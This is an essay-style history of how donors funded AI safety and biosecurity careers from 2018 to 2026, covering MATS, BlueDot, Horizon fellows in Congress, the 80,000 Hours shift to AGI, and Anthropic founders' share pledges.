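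A respirator stockpile could narrow the gap quickly, because a donor can buy respirators much faster than it can train researchers. Thirty million respirators at $10 each would cost $300 million. Before spending that much, a donor should see ordinary people wear them through a full week of work.

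## 2018–2026: Paid training and government fellowships

Until about 2018, people who took 80,000 Hours' advice and chose AI safety mostly had to find their own way into the field. Few professors supervised the subject, employers wanted applicants who had already done some research, and studying privately for a year meant giving up a year's salary. Open Philanthropy began supporting PhD students in 2018, but only a handful, most of whom already had good academic prospects. Over the next few years, it and other donors also began paying for online courses, research fellowships, grants to individuals and the salaries of people working in government.

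In *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, Asya reports that her team at Coefficient Giving gave away over $150 million in 2025 to bring people into work on catastrophic risks, mostly from AI. That is more than twice what Coefficient Giving spent on biosecurity that year. She argues that persuading an equally able friend to join the field for life nearly doubles a person's impact, perhaps for a few weeks' effort. She thinks many of the newest staff at AI safety research groups would do more good by starting or joining training programmes, though she has no rigorous way to compare the two kinds of work.

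The argument assumes the friend would not have come anyway. It also can't apply to everyone, since a recruit who only recruits others adds nothing until one of them does research or changes a policy.

### An online course and a research fellowship

BlueDot Impact grew out of reading groups that a few people in Cambridge started in 2021, when they wanted to work on AI safety and couldn't find a course. Participants in its free online courses read for two or three hours a week, then discuss the material for two hours with about eight others and a facilitator. Most courses take 25 to 30 hours over five weeks or five intensive days. BlueDot Impact has raised $35 million, and Asya lists it among her team's biggest grantees.

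BlueDot Impact says on its website that it has trained over 5,000 people since 2022. In a recruitment notice, it puts the total at over 7,000 and says hundreds of them work at Anthropic, DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute. Some may have worked there before they took the course, because BlueDot also teaches staff at AI companies. Even 700 people working at these organizations would be only a tenth of the larger total. The course may still be worthwhile as a cheap way to find the few people who want to go further.

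MATS, which Stanford students started alongside their degrees, is a common next step. It pairs each fellow with an experienced researcher who supervises their project. Its autumn 2026 programme runs for ten weeks, mainly in Berkeley and London. MATS's *Apply by Jun. 7* (2026) lists a stipend of $5,000 a month, $8,000 a month for computing, and housing and meals. MATS says over 80 percent of fellows then get a 6- to 12-month extension, with a stipend of $7,680 a month. The first ten weeks therefore cost about $30,000 a fellow before housing and meals, and a 12-month extension adds about $92,000 in stipend alone.

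About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 MATS cohort. A language model removed the clearly unsuitable applicants and scored the others, and about 600 then applied to particular mentors (MATS, 2026). MATS made about 120 offers, one for every 18 applicants. Anyone selected would have had a fair chance of finding research work elsewhere.

MATS has twice surveyed its alumni about what they did after the programme. Longterm Wiki summarises the survey of cohorts up to summer 2023, to which 72 people, or 46 percent, replied. Of those, 78 percent were working on AI alignment. The true share for these cohorts could be anywhere from 36 percent, if no non-respondents were working on alignment, to 90 percent, if all of them were.

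The second survey, in 2025, received 123 replies and is harder to use. MATS says in one place that 50 to 80 percent or more of respondents were at AI safety organisations, and in another that 83 to 100 percent were. It also reports that 94 percent of the latest cohort's respondents were at safety organisations and 100 percent were at frontier AI companies, so the categories must overlap heavily or contain mistakes. MATS treats the results as an upper bound on its effect, because successful alumni are more likely to reply.

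The alumni's views on what they gained are more informative. Thirty-two named better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Better skills add to the field. A stronger CV can too, by helping an employer choose the better researcher, but it may only move a fellow ahead of another applicant for the same job.

### Biosecurity fellows and career grants

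The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security started its Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity fellowship in 2012, well before AI safety had MATS, and Open Philanthropy has supported it since 2016. Each year, around 30 fellows from government, the armed forces, universities and companies attend workshops and meet senior people in the field while keeping their jobs. Most have already chosen a career in biosecurity, so the fellowship probably does more to connect them and advance their careers than to recruit them. Alumni who later take senior posts, such as running a health agency's preparedness office, might have done so without it.

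Open Philanthropy's biosecurity scholarships were for people at an earlier stage who wanted to work on global catastrophic biological risks. The money could pay for a graduate degree, an unpaid internship or a period of independent study. BlueDot's biosecurity course takes only 30 hours and requires no background in biology.

In AI safety, the Long-Term Future Fund has made many of the grants to individuals. In 2022 it funded Marius Hobbhahn, a PhD student in machine learning who wanted to try safety research on the side. He then paused his doctorate, joined MATS in early 2023, concluded that nobody was testing models for deception, and founded Apollo Research to do so. BlueDot has also begun making grants, some of which help people change careers. The *AI safety funder bulletin* forecasts that BlueDot will give about $4 million in 2026, up from nothing in 2025.

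A grant may deserve credit for only part of the career that follows it. One of the colleagues Asya quotes, who received a career development grant from Coefficient Giving, thinks he would probably have reached AI governance anyway, but that the money got him there much faster. Suppose a grant costs $50,000 and the career lasts 30 years. If the recipient would never have entered the field without it, the funder pays about $1,700 for each year of work. If the grant only brings the recipient in a year early, the funder pays $50,000 for that one extra year. That year may still be worth the money, especially to someone who expects transformative AI soon.

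### Asking people what had helped them

Between September and November 2020, Open Philanthropy surveyed the kind of people it wanted more of to find out which of these efforts mattered. They worked on, or were interested in, what it considered longtermist priorities, such as AI safety, biosecurity and building the effective altruism movement. Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* sets out the main results.

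Staff and their advisers chose whom to invite. The rough test was whether an adviser would give up a $150,000 donation to her second-favourite organisation to keep the person from being barred from the field. Of the 242 people invited, 217 responded, and each received $200 for what Rose guesses was about three hours' work. Advisers also gave each respondent's career a private numerical weight, so that helping one very promising person could count for more than helping several others.

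The survey measured influence in four ways, as Rose explains:

- Respondents wrote down whatever had most increased the good they expected to do, and picked the top four. "My mom" was a perfectly good answer.
- Staff counted every organisation, author, group or person that came up in those notes, however small its part.
- Respondents rated 34 listed organisations, writings and meeting places. "Helped me a lot" earned 10 points, "helped" 3 and "slightly helped" 1, with matching deductions for hindrance.
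- Respondents then named the three items on the list that had helped them most.

The table shows roughly how respondents divided the credit. Its last column comes only from the open question about the top four influences, because the list of 34 did not include individual acquaintances.

| Source of influence | Share of credit among listed items | Share when personal contacts also count |
|---|---|---|
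| Organisations | 60–70% | 40% |
| Books, blogs and other writing | 20–30% | 15% |
| Local groups, forums and other meeting places | 10–20% | 10% |
| Conversations with particular people | Not included | 30% |

80,000 Hours was among the most influential organisations on all measures, but no single item received more than 10 percent of the points. Local groups did at least as well as 80,000 Hours when respondents answered without a list. University groups received about two-thirds to three-quarters of the credit given to groups, and the groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard received 40 to 55 percent of it.

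A similar survey in 2023 had 329 respondents. When they listed their four main influences unprompted, 25 percent included a university group, 20 percent 80,000 Hours, 12 percent the movement's conferences and 11 percent Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing. LessWrong and the EA Forum had 4 and 3 percent. These are shares of respondents, each of whom could name four influences, so the 66 people who named 80,000 Hours gave it about 5 percent of the 1,316 possible mentions.

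Six people named MATS and five named the online AI safety course that became part of BlueDot. Both were very new at the time, and most respondents had entered the field by other routes. The surveys provide much stronger evidence for the older university groups than for the programmes that funders now spend so much on.

### From the surveys to the grants

Before the 2020 survey, staff had thought it plausible that a few recruitment efforts did over 100 times as much good as the others. The best items on the list got only about 40 times as many points as the worst, which favours backing many projects over searching for a single outstanding one. But the scoring made extreme differences hard to detect, because a respondent who owed her whole career to a student group could give it only ten times as many points as a blog she had found mildly useful.

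In 2023, 60 percent of respondents listed at least one organisation then funded by Open Philanthropy's team among their top four influences. Asya concludes that deliberate efforts reliably change careers, and that events can do so even when they are not especially good. Rose describes the 2020 findings more cautiously, as one of many kinds of evidence the grantmakers used.

Open Philanthropy's grants for this kind of work tripled between 2021 and 2022, then fell in 2023 to about twice their 2021 level. The surveys may have encouraged the increase, but longtermist money seemed plentiful everywhere in 2022. Open Philanthropy also increased its grants to 80,000 Hours. According to its records, it gave the organization $510,000 in 2018, $4.25 million for general support in October 2023, $6.6 million for general support a year later, and $2.7 million for marketing in 2025.

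### Why success stories are not enough

Rose acknowledges that the 2020 survey collected mostly success stories. Suppose 50 members of a university group later work on AI safety, and all 50 say the group was important. If 40 of them would have entered the field anyway, the group added ten people. If it also put off 20 others who would otherwise have entered the field, it left the field ten people smaller, but interviews with the 50 would not show this.

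The respondents also knew that Open Philanthropy was asking the questions. Some depended on it for funding, and their answers were not anonymous to it. Open Philanthropy ranked first or second when it appeared on a list, but 13th or 15th when respondents had to think of their own answers. Rose suggested largely ignoring its high ranking, partly because respondents might have been crediting it for other organisations it funded. In a sample of 50 responses, about a fifth of respondents preferred an item from the list to one they had just called a top influence.

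Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* was open to anyone in the movement and had about ten times as many respondents as Open Philanthropy's survey. Respondents most often chose personal contact with other effective altruists, 80,000 Hours' website, GiveWell and local groups as influences. This suggests that Open Philanthropy's advisers did not create the pattern by picking their friends. However, both surveys missed most of the people who had lost interest or never joined.

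Another question is what people did after they changed careers. A commenter on the *EA Meta Funding Landscape Report* wrote that "influence is not impact". He thought 80,000 Hours had drawn people away from valuable work on other causes. He had also often heard others complain that 80,000 Hours had probably done more than any other organisation to send effective altruists into jobs that make AI more powerful. The 2020 survey can't settle either objection. OpenAI scored well in it because its employees had high weights and tended to say that working there increased the good they would do. Someone who thinks OpenAI made the world more dangerous would subtract those points.

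A fairer test would compare people who got a place with similar people who didn't. MATS could do this quite easily, because it has far more good applicants than places. It could pick 240 applicants whom its mentors rated about equally and choose 120 of them by lottery. Three years later, independent researchers would trace all 240, including those who had left the field. If 60 percent of the fellows and 40 percent of those not chosen were doing safety research, the programme would have added 24 researchers. At $50,000 a place, each additional researcher would have cost $250,000.

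Even then, the true gain could be smaller than 24, because if safety organisations have a fixed number of jobs, some fellows will have taken posts that applicants who lost the lottery would otherwise have filled. The researchers would therefore have to check whether employers had created new jobs or just had better candidates for existing ones. They would also need reviewers to judge the quality of the work without knowing who had been a fellow. Although rejecting good applicants at random is uncomfortable, MATS already rejects most of them.

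### Salaries in Congress

Training programmes influence government slowly, through their graduates. The Horizon Institute for Public Service does so more directly, by paying the salaries of people with technical knowledge while they work in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for what became Horizon's first group of fellows.

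In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* made the Horizon fellowship widely known. It reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows. Three senators leading work on AI legislation, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a Horizon fellow who worked on AI or biosecurity. So did Richard Blumenthal, who wanted the government to license companies that develop advanced AI. His fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State.

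Critics told Politico that the fellows would draw attention away from harms AI was already causing, such as bias and misinformation. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, also feared that licensing would protect the leading companies from competition. Open Philanthropy had funded OpenAI, Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and Karnofsky was married to Anthropic's president. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog, argued that fellows should not work on issues where their funder has a policy interest.

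Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme had no policy agenda, did not select fellows for their beliefs about long-term risk and did not direct them to particular offices. He said Horizon now operated independently of Open Philanthropy, but would not say how much of its money still came from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, said it had played no active part in choosing, training or placing the fellows, even before Horizon became a separate organisation. Both men pointed out that TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science fund similar fellowships. The senators' offices that replied said senators made their own decisions or the fellow had a limited role.

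The suspicion of financial gain is the weakest part of the charge. Moskovitz promised to give any return from Anthropic to philanthropy, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had publicly opposed licensing that June. Levine argued that rules for the most advanced models would burden rich companies and spare small ones, although many experts told Politico they would do the opposite.

Critics had better grounds to complain about how fellows were selected. In an August 2022 document, Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but also that it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. Such a programme can lean towards one view even if it rejects no sceptics, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to apply.

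Stretton's rule would remove that problem, but strict enforcement would also threaten the older science fellowships, because most organisations that pay for experts in government care about the subject those experts work on. Congress could instead hire its own specialists, which Zwetsloot said he would prefer. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, suggested full disclosure of where fellows come from, which is a more practical standard until Congress does so. Horizon listed its fellows on its website, so Fortune (2023) exaggerated when it called the influence covert. However, Horizon did not meet Skaggs's standard, because it refused to say how much Open Philanthropy still paid.

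Critics had a better example of secrecy in RAND, a research institute that had received over $15 million from Open Philanthropy that spring. RAND researcher Jeff Alstott had shared a detailed licensing proposal with about 40 congressional staff and asked other recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND said he made the request because the draft wasn't final, and that its funders had no influence over its conclusions.

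### The dispute since 2023

Later critics often treated Horizon, RAND and Anthropic as parts of one network. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* repeated Stretton's complaint and noted that RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, had once sat on Horizon's advisory board. It also quoted Matheny's claim that RAND's analysis had informed export controls and an executive action on AI under President Biden. If he was right, Open Philanthropy's money helped shape policy, as Open Philanthropy had intended. Whether that was improper depends on how open RAND was about its role and whether its advice was good.

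The charge gained force when powerful people in Washington took it up. In October 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to win regulation that suited it. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had launched that summer to oppose candidates who wanted stricter AI laws. Its backers had far more obvious financial interests in AI policy than Horizon did, but the question of who should pay congressional staff remains open.

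According to Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, every fellow who had completed the programme stayed in policy or public service. The figure leaves out anyone who quit early, and people who apply for a government fellowship usually already want that kind of career. Supporters will still see it as a sign that Horizon supplies expertise the government lacks, while critics will see it as a sign that one donor's choices have effects long after the fellowship ends.

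Coefficient Giving still works on AI policy in Washington, and in 2026 it hired Caleb Watney to lead that work. Watney co-founded the Institute for Progress, a think tank that campaigns for faster scientific and technological progress. His background makes it harder to call the whole effort hostile to technology, but most of the funding still comes from Moskovitz and Tuna.

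## 2020–2026: 80,000 Hours narrows its advice to AGI

People find programmes such as MATS and Horizon through 80,000 Hours' job board. By 2020 the organisation's main introduction for new readers was its "key ideas" series, which argued openly for longtermism and gave most attention to AI and engineered pandemics. Readers who doubted the case for AI could still get advice on nuclear war, climate change or factory farming. In March 2025, 80,000 Hours announced that it would put its new effort into one subject, the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks.

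### Whether to work for an AI company

Before that announcement, 80,000 Hours' most disputed advice was about jobs at the companies trying to build AGI. In 2017, it had named OpenAI and DeepMind as leading employers of safety researchers. In June 2023, its *Should you work at a leading AI lab?* also considered jobs outside safety. It called such work an important option with great potential for career growth, but warned that some roles could do substantial harm.

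The case for joining a frontier AI company is strongest for people who would work on safety. According to 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), which has since replaced that guidance, they get stronger models, more computing power and more knowledgeable collaborators than they would find outside. A responsible company might also set an example for its rivals. In 2023 Anthropic published a "responsible scaling policy", which tied the development of stronger models to safety measures, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced comparable policies within a year. That example has looked weaker since February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate, as Semafor reported in "Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development".

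The case against is that most jobs at these companies help to bring AGI closer, which leaves everyone less time to make it safe. Suppose a company with 3,000 employees brings AGI forward by a year, and 1,000 people around the world are working on safety. The field loses 1,000 years of work, or a third of a year for each employee:

*1,000 researchers × 1 year ÷ 3,000 employees ≈ 0.33 years of safety work lost per employee*

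A safety researcher who spends three years at the company, and who could have done similar work at a nonprofit, would need its resources to make her about 11 percent more productive to offset the loss. That seems quite achievable. Someone who sells the company's products does no safety work that could offset it. The calculation leaves out the chance that the company itself builds the system that causes a catastrophe, and it assumes that all employees speed up AI development equally. 80,000 Hours thinks that people who make models larger speed it up most.

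80,000 Hours rejects the argument that none of this matters because the company would simply hire someone else. It says that the person who gets the offer is probably better than the runner-up, that high salaries suggest the companies are short of talent, and that replaceability is usually too hard to model to be given much weight. This is a striking change from its original case for earning to give, which relied on what another banker would have done in the same job.

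The advice became harder to defend in spring 2024, when several safety-focused employees resigned from OpenAI and the public learned that the company had used financial pressure to stop departing staff from criticising it. In July, Raemon (2024) asked 80,000 Hours to remove OpenAI from its job board. By then, 80,000 Hours had limited its OpenAI listings to information security and direct safety work, although in February a staff member had still defended non-safety roles at leading AI companies as good career steps. It kept the remaining listings because it did not regard a listing as an endorsement of the employer.

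*Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research* had already argued that applicants got no warning about the companies' past behaviour, and that some listed jobs looked like lobbying or engineering support. The narrower listings address the second criticism better than the first, because a reader who clicks through to an application may never see the long article about when to refuse the job.

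Koehler (2024) presented revised guidance that August in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, saying that the previous year's events had made 80,000 Hours more concerned. The recommendation became "it's complicated". The article advised against work that mainly speeds up progress, with exceptions, and told readers who did join a company to be willing to leave. It also warned that colleagues and generous pay can change a person's beliefs. This makes the advice to leave hard to follow, because employees have to judge the company after it has paid them for several years.

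### The bet on AGI

Brenton Mayer was interim chief executive of 80,000 Hours throughout 2023, while Howie Lempel dealt with the aftermath of FTX at Effective Ventures. Lempel decided in October not to return, and Niel Bowerman took over in January 2024. In its review of the period, 80,000 Hours (2025) says the long wait made ambitious plans difficult.

Bowerman's main decision, a little over a year later, was to focus 80,000 Hours more on AGI. AI had topped its list of problems since 2016, so the change was in how staff spent their time. 80,000 Hours' *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) gives several reasons. AGI could arrive much sooner than most staff would have predicted five years earlier, few people were working on the risks, and laws and norms were not yet fixed. The organisation also had too few writers and researchers to cover AI well while covering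 everything else.

In the original announcement, 80,000 Hours called AGI "by 2030" plausible. On the Effective Altruism Forum, where 80,000 Hours (2025) also posted the announcement, one commenter objected to part of the evidence, a forecast on the prediction site Metaculus that had moved from about 2057 in March 2022 to 2030. A system could satisfy the forecast question by passing some tests of coding and general knowledge, assembling a model car and imitating a person, without being able to do most people's jobs. Bowerman agreed that the forecast was a "mediocre proxy" and said he had included it mainly to show how far opinion had moved. The forecast has since become slightly later, and Metaculus's list of questions showed October 2032 in July 2026.

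After January 2026, 80,000 Hours also changed its wording on when AGI might arrive from "by 2030" to "within the next decade". It explained that it now thought AGI more likely between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, though it gave neither period a probability above half. It kept the same strategy, which is reasonable because few people were working on the risks, whichever date proved right. A later date also helps an organisation that mostly advises young people, because more of them will have time to become useful.

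The announcement mentioned concern for future generations only as one of several ideas that were still useful, and it never used the word "longtermism". Zach Groff, a commenter who worked on AI and was mostly persuaded of strong longtermism, argued that the choice to focus on AGI still depended on it, because without it global health or animal welfare would probably do more good per dollar. Arden Koehler, who ran the website, replied that putting AI first didn't require fanatical reasoning, though it might require "caring some about potential future beings". Her answer means that a view about future people was still part of the case, even though the announcement focused on forecasts.

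### What changed and what stayed online

| Programme | Before | After March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Podcast | About 12 of 38 episodes in 2024 focused on AI | About 80 percent planned for the next two years |
| Website | New articles on many problems | New articles almost entirely about AGI; old ones stay up but get less promotion |
| Advising | Already favoured people interested in AI | A higher bar, about 20 percent fewer calls, and invitations to promising people |
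| Job board | Jobs in many causes | AI jobs more prominent; a higher bar for most other causes |
| Video | Occasional films on several problems | A separate channel about AI |
| Headhunting | Paused in 2021, restarted in 2023 | Lists of candidates for jobs that help with AI |

The most visible result was the new YouTube channel, AI in Context. Its first long film retold *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI progress runs out of control within a few years. The film had nearly two million views in its first week, and 80,000 Hours soon counted 5.1 million. Staff also used language models to draft lists of candidates for employers, which cut the human work on a search from at least two hours to as little as five minutes. By 2026 they had partly reversed this because a few excellent searches for the best employers now seemed more valuable than many good ones, as 80,000 Hours explained in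 its *Half-year update* (2026).

The general career guide stayed online too. 80,000 Hours said its values had not changed and it was still neutral between causes, meaning it would follow the evidence to whichever one looked best. Many readers had understood neutrality to mean that an adviser would help them with any of several good causes.

### Objections and replies

Much of the disappointment was about losing a way into effective altruism. In the movement's 2024 survey, 59 percent of respondents said 80,000 Hours was important in getting them involved, a higher share than for anything else. A student organiser at the University of Chicago said his group would probably stop sending newcomers to 80,000 Hours for advice. Others feared that people who care about poverty or animals would see a website about AI and not return.

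Some critics thought the narrower focus could hurt even AI safety. If 1,000 people use the broad website and 10 percent go into AI safety, the field gains 100 people. If a narrower website loses 300 of those readers, more than 100 of the remaining 700, or about 14 percent, must choose AI safety for the field to benefit from the change. 80,000 Hours accepted that its audience might shrink. Koehler hoped to reach new people, including older professionals who respond to urgency, and thought the differences between careers were large enough to make up for the loss. Outsiders can't check this yet, because views of a film don't show how many people changed jobs.

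Several commenters asked why 80,000 Hours hadn't started a separate AI organisation and kept its own name for general advice. Staff replied that building a new audience would take too long, and that the existing website misled readers if it didn't show how urgent they thought AI was. The second reason is stronger. AI in Context drew a large audience within weeks under a new name, which casts some doubt on the first.

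The lack of consultation also upset people. In *The recent pivot by 80 000 hours to focus on AI*, BiologyTranslated (2025) asked why there had been no warning, since other advisers could have used the time to prepare. One person replied that the organisation had long favoured AI and that its bluntness made it easier for young people to form their own opinions. Staff had discussed the change for more than a year. 80,000 Hours did not have to put its strategy to a vote, but it could easily have given a few months' notice to smaller services such as Probably Good and Animal Advocacy Careers, which had to take over its role. Bowerman apologised for the hurt the announcement had caused.

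Another commenter asked what would happen to the organisation's reputation if AI stalled at an impressive but manageable level. Koehler answered that it would probably suffer, and that such a stall would be worse for 80,000 Hours but better for the world. She still preferred to tell readers what the staff believed, including how uncertain they were. Her answer is fair on the question of honesty, but it offers less to a reader who gave up another career because of the forecast. The staff did say, however, that not everyone should work on AI.

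The psychologist Geoffrey Miller made the opposite criticism. He saw no credible way for AGI's arrival to "go well" and wanted 80,000 Hours to campaign to stop it. He also thought that sending young effective altruists into AI companies had been a huge failure, since the companies had hired them and kept racing to build AGI. Koehler was less pessimistic about safety than Miller and thought it would be harder to get the whole world to stop, but said that research into how a pause could work fell within the new strategy.

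### Reach, results and money

80,000 Hours published its review of 2023 to mid-2025 mainly to inform outsiders, as it wasn't raising money at the time. It warned that the short format made the review more positive than it would otherwise have been.

| | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and contractors (full-time equivalent) | 14.7 | 24.1 | 36.8 |
| Spending | $3.15 million | $6.66 million | $10.38 million |
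| Website visits | 3.5 million | 4.6 million | 6.6 million |
| Podcast listening and viewing hours | 129,000 | 275,000 | 375,000 |
| Applications for advice | 909 | 5,663 | 9,444 |
| Advising calls | 284 | 1,423 | 1,317 |

These figures measure activity and come from the organisation's own records. Some, including the podcast hours, are estimates. Between 2022 and 2024, spending rose by 56 percent and total hours of engagement by 30 percent. A reader of 80,000 Hours' summary calculated that the cost per hour rose from $14.90 to $18.00. That comparison is a little harsh, because the spending also paid for the advising calls and the job board, which don't count towards the hours.

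Evidence about results comes mostly from what people reported. Those who had an advising call in 2024 rated its usefulness at 6.03 out of 7. 80,000 Hours knew of 142 people who had found a job or other position that year through its job board, and thought the true number might be up to three times as high. A later survey of 91 employers and other organisations identified about 181 more placements. For the 45 organisations that gave usable answers, the job board supplied about a fifth of the top candidates, but the number of weak applicants had also grown.

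The headhunting figures come closer to measuring the difference 80,000 Hours made. Staff carried out 491 searches from 2023 to mid-2025 and knew of 24 placements in which a search had played some part. In 15 cases in 2025, the employer hired someone who had not applied and whom it had not been considering. This shows that the employer found these people through the list, but it is weaker evidence for 80,000 Hours' claim that the jobs would probably have stayed empty otherwise.

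According to the review, 80,000 Hours spent $4.8 million on advertisements and YouTube sponsorships over two and a half years. Newsletter subscriptions doubled between 2022 and 2024, and the campaign met its targets for a long time. But a 2025 analysis found that the advertisements weren't attracting the most promising people cheaply enough, so the organisation cut its marketing budget from about $3 million a year to $1 million.

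The review gives no total for plan changes, which were once 80,000 Hours' main measure of success. Its appendix links to a handful of individual stories, including that of Katie Hearsum, who now chairs the board of the charity that collects the organisation's donations. Earlier, when 80,000 Hours was raising money for its separation from Effective Ventures, staff had explained that much of their evidence contained personal details or belonged to others. Since late 2025, short half-yearly updates have replaced the longer reviews, so outsiders have less information about the organisation as it grows. It reached 50 staff in early 2026.

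80,000 Hours also left out how much of its money came from each donor. The $6.6 million that Open Philanthropy gave it in late 2024 equals 64 percent of that year's spending, although the grant may have covered a different period. When 80,000 Hours became independent in April 2025, it gained two new boards, one for the company that runs its programmes and one for the charity, but no second donor of that size. Open Philanthropy, its main funder, was expanding its own AI programme at the same time and had little reason to question the new strategy. A donor who cared mostly about global health might have asked for the figures on plan changes.

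### Advice for someone drawn to biosecurity

In its announcement, 80,000 Hours suggested that someone else might start a careers service for biosecurity. It would still advise on biological risks where AI affects them, and it treats pandemic preparedness as relevant to AGI on its job board. The change therefore makes very little difference to people who want to screen DNA orders or test whether language models help attackers, but those who want to work on antibiotic resistance or ordinary influenza will find mostly older articles.

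BiologyTranslated, whom 80,000 Hours had helped to move from clinical medicine to biosecurity, did not know who else could have given the same help. Losing that help is a setback for a small field in which Snyder-Beattie's team already had to search for people to lead its projects. 80,000 Hours, the largest careers adviser in effective altruism, was reducing its work on biosecurity while the largest funder was trying to spend more on it.

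80,000 Hours was deciding where its own next hour of work would do the most good, so the change doesn't count against biosecurity as a career. A biologist with years of training faces a different choice. She can use the old profile to understand the field and the job board to find openings, then ask people at the Johns Hopkins centre or Coefficient Giving what they need. She should be more careful with 80,000 Hours' general advice about how soon to act, because its staff now write it with AGI in mind.

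### Todd's book and the three scenarios

In May 2026 Penguin Random House published Benjamin Todd's *80,000 Hours: How to Have a Fulfilling Career That Does Good*, a revised version of the career guide. The guide has changed less than any other part of the organisation's work. 80,000 Hours describes the book as neutral between causes and says it discusses AI where relevant. It has two new chapters on AI. The self-published 2017 edition reached about 60,000 readers, and Penguin hoped to reach 200,000 within two years.

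In an interview about the book with 80,000 Hours, Todd described three ways AI might develop:

- AI systems take over AI research within a couple of years, and AGI follows around 2028 to 2030.
- Shortages of computing power and other obstacles delay the automation of AI research until the early 2030s.
- Today's methods stop improving or become too expensive, and progress levels off, perhaps for decades.

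In February, forecasters he respected had told him the first step had a 10 percent chance of happening in 2026. By October it had not clearly happened. OpenAI said in "Research acceleration" (September 2026) that its systems could do well-defined research tasks lasting a few days, but people still directed them and set the priorities.

Todd disagrees that everyone should act as if the first scenario were true. Some people conclude that everyone should, because the world would be least prepared for that scenario and each person's help would matter most. Todd argues that a graduate who spends ten years rising through government might be able to help 10 or 100 times as much by the end, and that this preparation is wasted only if AGI arrives before then.

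An example with invented numbers shows why age matters. Let *p* be the chance that AGI comes before the training is finished, and suppose that help is worth five times as much in that case. A student who starts work now does 5 units of good if AGI comes early and 1 if it comes late. If she trains first, she does nothing in the early case and 10 in the late one. The two plans are equal when:

*5p + (1 − p) = 10(1 − p), so p ≈ 64 percent*

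She should train unless she thinks early AGI is more likely than that. For a senior official who could only double his usefulness by training, the 10 becomes a 2 and the threshold falls to about 17 percent. So two people with the same forecasts can both be right to make opposite choices.

The practical advice has changed more than this reasoning suggests. In 2017 Wiblin recommended technical safety research to people who could finish a doctorate at a top university. 80,000 Hours now promotes a guide to entering AI safety in three months through some reading, a BlueDot course, conversations with employers and a project to show them. Todd says that many organisations are short of managers, accountants, writers and policy staff. The newer advice opens the field to far more people. However, three months of preparation is more likely to be enough for an experienced accountant than for a new graduate,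 and both will compete with applicants who have read the same guide.

Todd now almost wishes he had gone into AI around 2016. He thought then that it was becoming urgent, but he kept building effective altruism because a community that wants to do good can switch causes when the evidence changes. Critics of the 2025 announcement were defending this earlier argument, and its strength now depends on how many years remain to switch.

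## 2025–2026: AI company fortunes as a source of safety funding

While 80,000 Hours was debating whether people should work at AI companies, some took jobs there and are now very rich, at least on paper. Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its seven founders and many staff had already promised much of their stock to charity, and AI safety funders had been planning around that money for most of a year.

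### Early stakes in Anthropic

Several safety donors invested in Anthropic when it was new. Jaan Tallinn led its $124 million funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz also took part. Tuna told Forbes India that this was before it was obvious that AI companies would make money. These investors stood to profit, unlike Open Philanthropy, whose 2017 grant to OpenAI came with a board seat but no shares. Bankman-Fried and his colleagues supplied most of a further $580 million round in 2022. FTX's bankruptcy estate sold its stake in 2024 for about $1.3 billion, missing nearly all of the later rise in Anthropic's value.

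In early 2025 Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit vehicle. Tuna said they wanted any large return to go to philanthropy and hoped to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". Forbes valued the stake at about $500 million that November. Anthropic's valuation has since risen about fourfold or more, so the stake could now be worth around $2 billion if the vehicle still holds all of it and new shares have not diluted it much.

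The transfer means the couple can't profit personally, but they will still have more to give away if Anthropic does well. They have not said publicly which nonprofit holds the shares, so outsiders can't check what it does with them.

Staff had few chances to sell before the listing. In 2025 Anthropic offered to buy up to 20 percent of the shares of people who had worked there for at least two years, with a limit of $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. The price valued the company at $61.5 billion. By February 2026, when Anthropic arranged a sale of up to $6 billion of staff shares, the valuation was $380 billion. Buyers reportedly struggled to find employees willing to sell, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* Many employees apparently thought the company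 was worth more. They were right, but keeping their shares left most of their future donations dependent on one company.

### What the founders and staff promised

Anthropic priced its shares at $83. That valued the company at about $1.1 trillion counting only issued shares, or about $1.5 trillion including shares it had promised but not yet issued.

The founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity. Share counts in Mint's *Meet the five Anthropic co-founders* make it possible to check the $112 billion that news reports attach to this pledge. Six of the founders own between 240 and 244 million shares each, and if the seventh owns about as many:

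*7 founders × 242 million shares × 80% × $83 ≈ $112 billion*

Anthropic's shares, offered at $83, opened at $111.50 on 19 November and fell below the offer price on 24 November, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing*. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Shares Sink Below $83 IPO Price*, gives a low of $75.61 that day and a close of $81.91. The founders' pledge was therefore worth about $151 billion at the opening price and $102 billion at the low.

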